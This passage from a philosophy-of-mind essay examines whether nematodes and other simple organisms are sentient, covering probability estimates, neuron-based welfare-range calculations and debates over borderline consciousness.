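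This doesn't make the limit arbitrary. If policymakers had to act on every possibility of sentience that evidence from vertebrates can't exclude, they would have to protect bacteria, severed spinal cords and perhaps thermostats. They also wouldn't know how, because nobody knows what would be good or bad for a thermostat. The second condition for candidacy addresses this problem, and it would be sensible whichever theory is true.

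The scheme would be harder to apply if behaviour and anatomy gave conflicting evidence. If wounded plants reliably sought out a painkiller, for example, R5 would still exclude them because they have nothing like a midbrain. Birch allows that new evidence could widen the range, so the exclusion of plants is best understood as a statement about present evidence. "Not a candidate" means that there is no basis for precautions, which is a weaker claim than "does not feel".

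### Why comparisons are firmer

When evidence is this thin, Birch finds it safer to say that one animal is more likely to be sentient than another. For example, an adult insect is more likely to be sentient than a larva of the same species, even if nobody can say how likely either is.

Bayes' rule shows why it is easier to compare two organisms than to estimate how likely each is to be sentient. Suppose they are alike except that one has an extra marker, which triples the odds of sentience. A sceptic who gives the organism without the marker a 0.1 per cent chance of feeling should give the other about 0.3 per cent. Someone more sympathetic, who starts at 25 per cent, should go up to 50 per cent. Their estimates for each organism differ by a factor of more than a hundred, but they agree about which is more likely to feel, because whatever made their starting estimates differ affects both organisms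 equally.

Ranking two organisms works best when one does at least as well as the other on everything that matters. The worm roughly meets this condition against *E. coli*, but not against the box jellyfish. The jellyfish has more neurons and far better eyes, while the worm has a single brain and known nociceptors. Ranking these two requires deciding how much each difference counts, and theories disagree about that. A biopsychist, who holds that all living things are sentient, would also reject ranking the worm above *E. coli*.

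Comparisons are also of little help in deciding what to do. "A worm is more likely to feel than a plant" is true if the chances are 90 and 80 per cent, and also if they are one in a thousand and one in a billion. A decision about pesticides might depend on which pair is closer to the truth.

### Attempts at numbers

The four researchers at Rethink Priorities disagreed about whether to publish probabilities, and two thought it was a bad idea. As a compromise, Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues published an unofficial opinion piece later in 2019, in which each could give a personal view. Marcus Davis and Peter Hurford gave numbers, while Daniela Waldhorn gave only a ranking in words. The table shows their answers beside the shares of the 53 signs that the team had found.

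| | Signs probably present | Signs with no evidence | Waldhorn: conscious? | Davis's highest figure | Hurford's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 41% | 45% | Probably no | Under 1% | Under 2% |
| Moon jellyfish | 12% | 64% | Probably no | Under 1% | Under 3% |
| Protists, such as *Paramecium* | 24.5% | 43% | Very probably no | About 1 in a billion | Under 1% |
| Plants | 10.5% | 44% | Very probably no | About 1 in 100 million | Under 1% |
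| Bacteria and archaea | 10% | 43% | Very probably no | About 1 in 10 billion | Under 1% |

Protists show twice as many of the signs as moon jellyfish, but all three researchers judged the jellyfish more likely to be sentient, so they weren't simply counting signs. The most sophisticated abilities that Rethink Priorities found in protists, such as habituation and simple conditioning, often occur unconsciously in people. Davis was surprised to find conditioned learning almost everywhere, even in the lower body of a mouse with a severed spine, and so largely disregarded it.

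Some of the entries are also out of date or open to dispute. The jellyfish figures predate the box jellyfish experiment and concern a different species that lacks such elaborate eyes. For the worm, the team reported no significant evidence of trade-offs, although the fructose-ring experiments had been published three years earlier.

Davis and Hurford both seem to think plants are unlikely to be sentient, but Hurford's "under 1 per cent" allows a figure a million times higher than Davis's highest. Davis explains that estimating the chance that a plant feels amounts to estimating the chance that nearly everything Davis understands about sentience is wrong. Nobody has a record of similar cases from which to calculate that chance. Davis therefore trusts the ranking more than the numbers, and warns against using the numbers directly in cost-effectiveness calculations.

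Hurford published numbers to make disagreements more precise. Jason Schukraft, the fourth member of the team, refused to do so. He argued that a probability for one species is of little practical use, because real policies affect much larger groups and depend on how much each animal's welfare counts. He also argued that scientists might think less of a group that published such speculative figures, and that because "caveats don't fit into spreadsheets", readers would remember the numbers and forget the warnings.

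Duffy later combined the three opinions into a single estimate for Rethink Priorities in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, giving each equal weight. To do this, Duffy converted Waldhorn's "probably no" into a range of 10 to 35 per cent. The combined starting estimate for *C. elegans* had a mean of 7.8 per cent but a median of only 0.5 per cent. Nearly all of the mean came from the range Duffy chose for "probably no", because its midpoint is 22.5 per cent and a one-third weight makes that 7.5 percentage points of the mean.

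Duffy then adjusted the estimate by comparing the worm's features with those of unconscious processes in people, running 10,000 simulations to allow for doubt about which features the worm has. An animal's probability rises if it has more of the features than the unconscious processes do and falls if it has fewer. But Duffy used the fourth root of the ratio, a choice Duffy calls somewhat arbitrary, so an animal with half as many features would lose only about 16 per cent of its starting probability. After the adjustment, the mean estimate was 6.8 per cent and the median 0.4 per cent.

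People later cited the 6.8 per cent figure in arguments about soil animals. It mostly reflects how one researcher interpreted another's two words, rather than a measurement. Duffy has since said that a lower figure would be more appropriate and the true chance is much closer to zero.

### Multiplying by the number of worms

Even a small chance could matter if there are enough worms. Soils contain roughly 4.9 × 10^20 nematodes, or about 60 billion for each person. Grilo (2025), in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, estimates the total welfare of such a population by multiplying the number of animals by their welfare range and by how well their lives go. An animal's *welfare range* is the difference between the best and the worst it can feel over a given time, compared with the same difference in a human. *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals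 have negative lives?* estimates it from neurons:

welfare range = (the animal's neurons ÷ a human's neurons)^k

The exponent *k* sets how strongly the number of neurons affects an animal's range. If *k* is 0, every animal has the same range as a human, however many neurons it has. An animal with half as many neurons as a human has half the human range if *k* is 1, and a quarter if *k* is 2.

Grilo includes the probability of sentience in the welfare range, but its effect is easier to see if it is separate:

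expected total = number of worms × probability of sentience × welfare range

If nematodes have a 1 per cent chance of being sentient, and each has 302 neurons compared with a human's 86 billion, then with *k* = 1 a worm's welfare range is 302 ÷ 86 billion, or about 3.5 × 10^−9 of a human's. The expected total for all the worms is 4.9 × 10^20 × 0.01 × 3.5 × 10^−9, which is equivalent to about 17 billion people, or about twice the world's population. Other exponents give very different totals.

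| Exponent *k* | Welfare range of one worm | Expected total, in human equivalents | Compared with 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.9 × 10^18 | 600 million times as much |
| 0.5 | 5.9 × 10^−5 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 35,000 times as much |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^−9 | 17 billion | Twice as much |
| 1.5 | 2.1 × 10^−13 | 1 million | One 8,000th as much |
| 2 | 1.2 × 10^−17 | 60 | One 140-millionth as much |

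The total falls by almost 17 orders of magnitude from the top row to the bottom. The probability matters far less. Cutting it from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent makes the total ten times smaller, and raising *k* by only 0.12 has the same effect. Whether a worm's chance of feeling is 7 per cent or 0.4 per cent is therefore less important than the value of *k*.

Grilo's own totals vary in the same way. For soil ants, termites, mites, springtails and nematodes together, Grilo calculates a total 418 million times the size of the human total with an exponent of 0.19, and 977,000 times with an exponent of 0.5. Both totals are negative because Grilo estimates that these animals' lives are bad overall.

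No experiment shows which exponent is right. The cerebellum contains most of a person's neurons but seems to contribute nothing to what the person feels, which is a reason to doubt that the formula should use neuron number.

### Acting on the result

The case for multiplying a small chance of sentience by the number of organisms begins with consistency, since people already wear seat belts and buy fire insurance against harms that probably won't happen. If a worm's chance of feeling were rounded down to zero, no number of worms could ever matter, whether a thousand or 10^20. Someone who thinks that the chance is 1 per cent, and that welfare matters wherever it occurs, needs a reason not to multiply that chance by the number of worms.

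The multiplication can lead to extreme conclusions. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) discusses the possibility that utilitarians would have to put vast numbers of tiny beings ahead of people. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) argue that certain ethical principles, combined with recent science, would give humanity a radically lower priority. They add that some people will find this absurd enough to reject the principles.

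One can object to the calculation without deciding whether its conclusion is absurd. Nematodes are so similar to each other that probably either most of them feel or none do, so a 1 per cent chance that they feel doesn't mean that one in a hundred does. By far the most likely total is zero, but there is a small chance that it is a hundred times the expected total. Acting on that chance is a single large gamble with no record to learn from, whereas seat belts guard against small risks spread over many separate journeys, and experience shows how often people crash.

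The calculation also can't show whether it would be better to have more worms or fewer. Ploughing up a meadow might do them great harm or spare them suffering, depending on whether their lives are good or bad, and nobody knows how to find out which. A larger total therefore makes the decision more important but no clearer. Grilo, who thinks nematodes may well have more than a 10 per cent chance of being sentient, recommends research on soil animals rather than changing how people use land for their sake.

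There is also no obvious place to stop. Soils contain about 600 million times as many bacteria and archaea as nematodes. *Cognitive Abilities of Unicellular Organisms* cites an estimate that microbes account for 80 to 90 per cent of the metabolism in soil, and Tomasik concludes that if single cells deserve even a tiny amount of concern, the implications could be immense. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* argues that microbes outweigh even nematodes on the assumptions behind Rethink Priorities' main estimates of welfare ranges, which give some weight to methods that don't depend on neurons. The neuron formula gives microbes no weight whenever *k* is above zero, but only because it assumes that an organism without neurons has no welfare, which biopsychists deny.

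Bob Fischer, who led the project behind those estimates, thinks that its method doesn't apply to silkworms or anything simpler. That limit is reasonable, since the method wasn't designed for such animals, but it doesn't show that a nematode's welfare counts for nothing.

Many people would also refuse to let a tiny chance of an enormous result outweigh everything else. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which an unarmed mugger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However unlikely the promise is, the mugger can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Ignoring probabilities below a fixed threshold would solve the problem, but there is no agreed threshold, and the probability estimates for nematodes fall on both sides of some plausible ones.

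These objections are strong enough to rule out large sacrifices of human or farm animal welfare for the sake of worms. They are much weaker against research, which costs little and might show that nematodes meet more or fewer of the criteria than they seem to. Birch's scheme reaches a similar result without any multiplication, making nematodes an investigation priority because people affect them and better evidence could make them sentience candidates. Decisions about sacrifices for them can wait until someone knows what, if anything, is bad for a worm.

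## Ignorance of a fact, or no definite fact

If "sentient" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, nematodes might be among them, and then no experiment would settle whether they are sentient. Someone who says there is a 10 per cent chance that nematodes are sentient seems to assume instead that they either feel or don't, and that nobody has yet found out which. Philosophers have mostly debated whether consciousness has borderline cases, but an organism can't be sentient without being conscious, so their arguments bear on sentience too.

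### A series with no obvious gap

The bacterium *E. coli*, the ciliate *Stentor*, a box jellyfish, a nematode and a honeybee can be ranked roughly by what they can do, though the jellyfish and the nematode could swap places because each does some things better than the other. The gaps between neighbours are large, but intermediate organisms once filled many of them. A honeybee's ancestors include animals with much simpler nervous systems and, further back, single cells, and each generation closely resembled the one before. If bees are conscious and the first cells were not, consciousness must have appeared somewhere along that line.

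The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, sets out four possible views of what is conscious:

1. Nothing is.
2. Everything is, including electrons.
3. There is a sharp line, with a conscious organism on one side and an almost identical unconscious one on the other.
4. There are borderline cases, which are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not.

One of these options must be true, and Schwitzgebel argues for borderline cases by trying to rule out the others. Biopsychists, who tie consciousness to life, must accept a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious things if there is one between living and non-living things. If viruses are a borderline case of life, biopsychists should accept borderline cases of consciousness too.

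### Nothing, everything or a sharp line

Few people believe that nothing is conscious, because anyone with a toothache seems to have proof to the contrary. Some philosophers, including Keith Frankish and François Kammerer, deny that anyone is conscious in the special sense philosophers usually intend. Schwitzgebel replies that they still need a term for what a toothache has and the unnoticed adjustments that keep a walker upright lack. One can still ask where in the series that property begins.

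Panpsychists accept that everything is conscious, and some do so partly to avoid borderline cases. Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, argues that if experience is a non-physical property of physical things and vagueness is a feature of language, it can never be vague whether a thing is conscious. But most panpsychists want to say that a bee is a subject of experience, while a pair of electrons, one in the bee and one on Mars, is not. They then have to say which combinations of particles are subjects, and the boundary must again be sharp or vague. They could avoid this by counting every combination as a subject, but then, by Schwitzgebel's estimate, each particle in a person's body would belong to something like 10^(10^79) subjects.

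The main argument against a sharp line is that most scientific theories tie consciousness to something that comes in degrees, such as how widely a brain shares information or how flexibly an animal learns. If consciousness depends on connecting two events across a gap in time, for example, it is hard to see why an animal that can bridge 1.3 seconds should be conscious and one that can bridge only 1.2 seconds should not.

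A gradual change can have a sudden effect, though, as when cooling water freezes. Schwitzgebel answers that freezing changes many properties of water at about the same time, whereas animals' abilities form something closer to a continuum. Even water passes through intermediate states as it freezes. The organisms in the series support the idea of a continuum. *Stentor* habituates without neurons, jellyfish sleep without a brain, and worms make trade-offs but have failed at trace conditioning. If consciousness began suddenly at a point where little else changed, it would make almost no difference to what an organism does, and behaviour would be a poor guide to it.

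The sharp line might instead separate no experience from a tiny amount of it. Schwitzgebel compares this to the difference between having no money and having a penny, and suggests picturing the visual field shrinking to a grey dot and then disappearing. It is hard to find an organism that would have only the dot. A box jellyfish steers using its 24 eyes, so if it sees anything consciously, it probably sees more than a dot. The same reasoning applies to simpler senses, and suggests that the smallest experience would belong to something about as simple as a thermostat. This argument is weaker than the one about freezing, because people process a lot of visual detail unconsciously, and a jellyfish might likewise steer by unconscious vision and feel only a faint urge to turn.

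Supporters of integrated information theory can accept a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious systems, because a system's phi is either zero or more than zero. Epistemicists can accept one too. These philosophers, such as Timothy Williamson, think that even "bald" has an exact boundary at some number of hairs, though nobody can discover the number and nothing important happens there. Schwitzgebel suggests that epistemicists read the argument as showing that "conscious" is a word like "green", whose edges are hard to find and matter little. Whether an electron is in its lowest energy level is different, because that boundary exists in nature.

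If consciousness depends on something graded, borderline cases are possible, but it doesn't follow that any living organism is one. In a paper on materialism and the moral status of animals, Birch (2022) points out that all living mammals definitely have a neocortex, although there were probably borderline cases while it was evolving. Similarly, the borderline region between jellyfish and bees might contain no living species, or it might contain nematodes.

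### Why "conscious" might have no borderline cases

In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), Michael Antony argues that both concepts are sharp. On Schwitzgebel's account of the argument, a person who fully grasps a vague concept can conceive of something changing gradually to produce a series from clear cases through borderline ones to clear non-cases. For baldness, the amount of hair changes. Antony finds nothing that could play the same role for consciousness. He rules out having a point of view because anything with a point of view is already conscious, and the number of neurons because the ordinary concept of consciousness leaves open whether consciousness depends on anything physical.

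Jonathan Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, reaches the same conclusion by another route:

1. Whenever something is a borderline case, some description of it would show any sufficiently competent speaker why. For example, "earns roughly $200,000 a year" shows why a person is, in some contexts, a borderline case of "rich".
2. One can conceive of zombies, beings physically just like conscious ones but with no experience. So however complete a physical description of a worm is, a competent speaker can still suppose that the worm definitely feels nothing.
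3. No physical description can therefore show that the worm is a borderline case.
4. Descriptions of experience can't show it either. A person who is falling asleep, or who can hardly hear a fading tone, may still be definitely conscious until some exact moment.
5. So "conscious" has no borderline cases.

Simon compares consciousness to a lamp, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives any light at all. He also allows that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle. So even on his view, an organism could be a borderline case of sentience if it definitely had experiences but none of them clearly felt bad or good.

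The first step of Simon's argument is the weakest. Schwitzgebel notes that people in 1500 used the word "alive" well enough without understanding the full range of possible cases, and may have thought of life as all or nothing. No description of a virus would have shown them that it was a borderline case. Our concept of consciousness may be in the same position now, and Antony concedes that it might change as knowledge improves.

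Michael Tye used to think that consciousness was vague, but in his 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* he argues that part of it must be sharp (Schwitzgebel 2021, *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness*). Tye still thinks that anything grounded in ordinary physical processes must have fuzzy boundaries, but he now also thinks that there are no convincing examples of borderline consciousness. A person who wakes up groggy, for instance, is definitely having a groggy experience. To reconcile these views, he proposes that quarks have a basic property, *consciousness\**, which is always either present or absent. An animal is conscious when this property belongs to states that represent something and are ready to guide its behavior. Tye thinks honeybees are conscious and box jellyfish are not, which leaves room for borderline cases between them, where many people would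 put the worm.

Tye's proposal requires us to accept a lot for what it achieves. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that whether a state is ready to guide action is a matter of degree, so it would be arbitrary for consciousness\* to pass from particles to an animal's states at any exact point. The reviewer thinks Tye should have accepted that consciousness is vague. People once thought that life required a vital force, which a thing either had or lacked, and they gave up that idea without concluding that nothing was alive. The belief that consciousness must have a sharp boundary may likewise be left over from the idea that it is non-physical.

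Much of the resistance to borderline cases of consciousness comes from the difficulty of imagining one. We can imagine that a snail has a dim feeling or none, but a dim feeling is still a feeling, so there seems to be no middle case. Schwitzgebel agrees that this is intuitive but thinks that no one could imagine a borderline case in this way, because they would have to imagine what it is like to be in a state that isn't definitely like anything. Someone would make a similar mistake if they looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only definitely bald people and concluded that nobody was borderline bald. Borderline consciousness contains no contradiction, and people accept other things they can't picture, such as a number whose square is −1.

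The philosopher Geoffrey Hall objects instead that arguments like Antony's and Simon's assume we could recognise a borderline case if we met one. If consciousness is vague, our knowledge of it might be vague too. When it is unclear whether a snail has any experience, it may also be unclear whether anyone knows that the snail is a borderline case. We should then expect to have no agreed examples of borderline cases, so their absence is little evidence that consciousness has a sharp boundary. The reviewer of Tye's book adds that imagining an experience from the inside means putting oneself into a state resembling it, so an attempt to imagine a borderline experience would be only a borderline success.

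Being a borderline case is also different from having faint experiences. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses a thought experiment in which surgeons replace the neurons of a man watching a basketball game, one at a time, with silicon chips that do the same job. If chips can't produce experience, Mogensen suggests, it could be indefinite halfway through whether the man experiences anything. On this view, the colours need not have faded or the noise grown muffled, because the only experience he could be having is the original vivid one. Similarly, if a worm were a borderline case, it might be indefinite whether it was in pain at all, but this would not make its pain mild.

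### Three accounts of the doubt

These arguments suggest three accounts of why it is so hard to say whether a worm is conscious. On the *hidden line* account, the difficulty is ordinary ignorance of a fact, because there is an exact boundary and nobody knows which side of it the worm is on.

On the *unsettled word* account, "conscious" clearly applies to people and clearly doesn't apply to stones, but nothing about the word or the world determines exactly how simple an organism can be and still count as conscious. Schwitzgebel defends this kind of vagueness.

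On the *rival kinds* account, "conscious" refers loosely to several real properties that occur together in people but separately in other organisms. The philosopher David Papineau compares it to a traditional Inuit word for whale oil, after traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. The word covered the new product if it meant anything that looked and burned that way, but not if it meant a substance from whales. There may be no answer as to which it meant, even though nobody is missing any facts about either oil.

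Birch develops Papineau's idea. In people, a certain function, perhaps broadcasting information across the brain, always occurs together with the neurons that carry it out. Other animals may perform the same function with different neurons. Birch argues that on one popular form of materialism, nothing settles whether "conscious" refers to the function or to the neurons. He compares this with Peter Carruthers's example of someone who calls certain places "that sort of neighbourhood". Where the speaker lives, those places are both well off and nearly free of guns. In a country where the two don't go together, it may be unclear which places are of that sort.

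Nicholas Shea has suggested looking at the predictions people make with such a phrase. If people predict that litter in "that sort of neighbourhood" will soon disappear, and it does because the residents are well off, then the phrase refers to wealth. Birch doubts that this helps with consciousness. People predict, for instance, that they will remember what they consciously saw. A psychologist could explain why they remember it by the function and a neuroscientist by the neurons, and both explanations would work.

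On the rival kinds account, *E. coli* is definitely not conscious, because it has neither a mammal's neurons nor, on any strict definition, the function. A honeybee may have the function without the neurons, so its status is indefinite. The worm's status depends on how loosely one defines the function. The account therefore raises more doubt about bees than about bacteria, even though the evidence of feeling is much stronger for bees.

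Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, replies that this widespread indeterminacy arises only if people's concept of consciousness has no useful links to behaviour or brain function. If the concept includes, for example, the idea that beings are usually conscious of the objects they report, that link could favour one of the rival properties over the others. Dung expects that only a few ordinary borderline cases would then remain. This may be right for animals fairly similar to people. The reply is less helpful for worms and jellyfish, because they report nothing and ordinary speakers had no reason to consider their abilities when learning the word "consciousness".

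### Does the dispute survive full knowledge of the mechanism?

One might try to tell these accounts apart by imagining that people learn everything about how an organism works. If they then agree about whether it feels, they had only lacked a fact, but if they still disagree, the word "feels" may be too vague to settle the question.

Researchers have already mapped much of the circuit that controls whether a nematode worm crosses a barrier to reach food. Zalucki and colleagues conclude that such a circuit probably produces no experience, while Andrews still presumes that worms are conscious. Their disagreement despite this knowledge suggests that the concept of consciousness is vague, and that there may be no definite fact about whether worms are conscious.

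But a missing theory would explain the disagreement equally well. Suppose two people in 1500 had learned how many protons there were in every atom of a lump of yellow metal. Without modern chemistry, they could still have argued about whether it was gold. There was a definite answer, since gold is the element with 79 protons, but they wouldn't have known that the proton count settled the question. People who know a worm's circuit may be in the same position. They also know much less about the rest of its nervous system, so the test hasn't really been run even for the worm.

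A better version of the test is to assume a theory of consciousness, apply it to what is known about the organism, and see whether any doubt remains about whether the organism is sentient. If each theory gives a clear answer but the answers differ, the doubt is about which theory to believe. If a theory makes the organism a borderline case, it is more likely that there is no definite fact.

| Organism | Doubt that remains once one assumes a theory | Most likely source of the doubt |
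|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Very little, since most theories exclude it and biopsychism includes it | Which theory is right |
| Plants | Little, for the same reason | Which theory is right |
| *Stentor* and *Paramecium* | Little, for the same reason | Which theory is right |
| Sea anemones | A lot, since nobody knows where the nerve net stores what it learns | Missing facts |
| Box jellyfish | A lot, since it is unclear how far the rhopalia share information, and how much sharing is enough | Missing facts and an unsettled word |
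| *C. elegans* | Some, since it has a nerve ring but perhaps no map of its surroundings | An unsettled word, as well as the choice of theory |
| Honeybees | Some, since they may share a function with people but not the neurons | Rival kinds |

The table depends on reading each theory fairly strictly. A loose definition of a global workspace would make even bacteria doubtful cases. Merker's theory, read strictly, excludes the worm. The worm looks most like a borderline case on theories that require only enough integration, because its nerve ring combines signals.

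Reber and colleagues think *E. coli* clearly feels, and Robinson and colleagues think it clearly doesn't, although both accept the same account of how it swims. Their dispute is therefore not about where a bacterium falls on an agreed scale, and calling *E. coli* a borderline case would misdescribe both views.

Doubt about which theory is right could come from ignorance of a fact or from rival kinds. If two theories disagree about when people are conscious, experiments on people might show that one of them is wrong. But no such experiment can decide between a function and the neurons that carry it out. The man with silicon chips in Mogensen's example would report a vivid basketball game at every stage, whether the function or the neurons mattered. The same difficulty arises for a perfect software copy of a worm, which would have the worm's functions without its cells. The rival kinds account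 is most plausible in these cases, though there could also be a fact that nobody can ever discover.

For jellyfish and anemones, it is too early to conclude that the word "sentience" is too vague to give an answer, because a few experiments could resolve some of the uncertainty. For example, testing whether an untrained rhopalium responds to what another has learned might show that a jellyfish has no shared memory. That would make it a clearer case of an animal that isn't sentient, according to theories that require information to be widely shared.

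### What a 10 per cent chance means

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer distinguishes two kinds of partial belief, and the distinction affects what people mean when they give a probability that a worm is sentient. *Standard partial belief* is ordinary uncertainty, such as being unsure whether it will rain. *Vagueness-related partial belief* is being inclined both ways about a borderline case. *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases* (Wright, 2006) describes an onlooker watching soldiers march past, each shorter than the last. The onlooker grows less confident in calling them tall, but doesn't think that some hidden fact about their tallness is becoming less likely.

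The two kinds of belief combine differently. MacFarlane's *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* gives an example with coins. If someone is about to toss two fair coins, one should believe to degree 0.5 that the first will land heads and to the same degree that the second will land tails, but only to degree 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) that both will happen. Now suppose that the first coin is borderline shiny and the second borderline old, and that after a good look one half-believes that the first is shiny and half-believes that the second is old. It doesn't seem irrational to half-believe both together. On Schiffer's rule, belief in the combination is as strong as belief in whichever part one believes less.

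Someone who gives nematodes a 10 per cent chance of being sentient can check what they mean by that number by combining the claim with another one. If they mean ordinary uncertainty, they should give only a 1 per cent chance that nematodes are sentient and that some unrelated event with a 10 per cent chance, such as rain tomorrow, also happens. If they mean that nematodes are a borderline case, they can add another borderline claim that they accept to degree 0.1, perhaps that a certain coin is old, and still accept the two together to degree 0.1.

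If there is a hidden line between sentient and non-sentient organisms, a 10 per cent credence that worms are sentient is an ordinary probability, and someone who learned where the line was would move to 0 or 100 per cent. If the meaning of "sentient" is unsettled, someone who knew all the facts could still accept "worms are sentient" to degree 0.1. They would mean that worms are much more like the clear non-cases than the clear cases, not that there is a 10 per cent chance of anything.

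The rival kinds account gives a similar result. Wright uses an invented word, "schmall", which applies to anyone under five feet six and not to anyone over six feet. Nobody has said whether a man of five feet ten is schmall. If people feel any pull towards calling him schmall, it isn't uncertainty about his height, and it doesn't weaken when they combine that claim with a similar one. Likewise, someone might know that a worm has one of the properties "conscious" loosely picks out and lacks the others. Their 10 per cent would then express a slight inclination to use the word for the property the worm has.

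Most people's doubt is probably a mixture of the two. MacFarlane describes Schiffer's example of a man who doesn't know how many hairs someone has and who, for some of the possible numbers, would be inclined both to call that person bald and to deny it. The table applies Schiffer's method to three imaginary people who might all answer "10 per cent" if a survey asked how likely nematodes are to be sentient.

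| | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that worms definitely feel | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Chance that worms are a borderline case | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Chance that worms definitely don't feel | 90% | 0% | 85% |
| Degree of acceptance if worms are borderline | – | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10% | 10% | 5% + (10% × 0.5) = 10% |

A decisive discovery could make the first person certain either way. The second believes there is nothing more to discover. The third would learn something from research but might end up inclined toward both answers. The published estimates for nematodes don't distinguish these cases, so two researchers who give the same figure may disagree about whether further experiments could settle the question.

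Schiffer's rules also have a fault that matters for comparing organisms. In a case adapted from MacFarlane, suppose bees and worms are both borderline cases, and someone accepts "bees are sentient" to degree 0.5 and "worms are sentient" to degree 0.4. Under the rules, this person should accept "worms are sentient and bees are not" to degree 0.4, the same degree as "both are sentient". That can't be right, because the features that make worms candidates for sentience make bees stronger candidates. The rules need repair, but the example of the two coins still shows that there is more than one kind of partial belief.

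### How much a borderline organism's interests count

Birch holds that interests that register in a being's experience deserve higher priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious. If there is no definite fact about whether a worm has experiences, there is also no definite fact about whether its interests deserve that priority.

Suppose a chemical harms a thousand worms, and each harm would count as one unit of suffering if worms definitely felt it. Someone might think there is a definite answer to whether worms feel the harm, and a 10 per cent chance that they do. For that person, there is a 90 per cent chance that the total is zero and a 10 per cent chance that it is a thousand, so the average is 100, and acting on that average is a gamble. Someone who is sure that worms are a borderline case faces no gamble, but needs another way to decide how much the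 harm counts.

They might count each worm at a tenth of its full value, which again gives 100 units. Under this rule, people who refuse to bet on tiny chances of enormous outcomes could not cite that refusal as a reason to ignore soil nematodes, because no bet would be involved. But the rule needs a separate argument. The figure of 0.1 measures how willing someone is to apply a word, and it would be strange if the importance of a worm's injury depended on that. Saying that a borderline pain must be mild would not justify the discount either, because indefinite experience is not the same as faint experience.

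Another option is to treat borderline cases as if they definitely felt or definitely didn't. According to Dung, Birch examined several rules for acting when moral status is indefinite and found all of them unsatisfactory. Each rule treats borderline organisms the same as either those that definitely matter or those that definitely don't. Kammerer takes the problem as a reason to stop basing moral status on consciousness.

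Dung thinks this goes too far, because ethics has borderline cases anyway. Suppose a person ought to give $10 a month to charity but has no duty to give a million. There is probably no exact cent at which the duty ends, but the duty to give $10 is still real. Basing moral status on something else, such as preferences or the ability to reason, wouldn't avoid the problem, because those come in degrees too. A few borderline organisms therefore don't threaten the idea that feeling matters morally. Having mostly borderline animals, as the rival kinds account might imply, would be more worrying.

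On that account, people who knew which properties a worm has would still have to decide which of them deserve concern. They might decide that a state that drives a worm away from harm matters even if it lacks other features of human pain, or that it matters only if the animal also represents what is happening to its body. Further experiments could show which of these properties the worm has, but not how much each one matters. Some philosophers would find it hard to accept that choosing how to use a word could settle a moral obligation, and they have good reason to want an argument about the properties themselves.

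This also affects Birch's policy scheme, which depends on judging whether there is a realistic possibility that an organism is sentient. That test makes sense if the answer is a fact that nobody yet knows. If researchers established that nematodes were a borderline case, there would be no further possibility to assess. Citizens' panels would have to decide directly what precautions a borderline case deserves, and they could reasonably give it some protection without claiming that it is definitely sentient.
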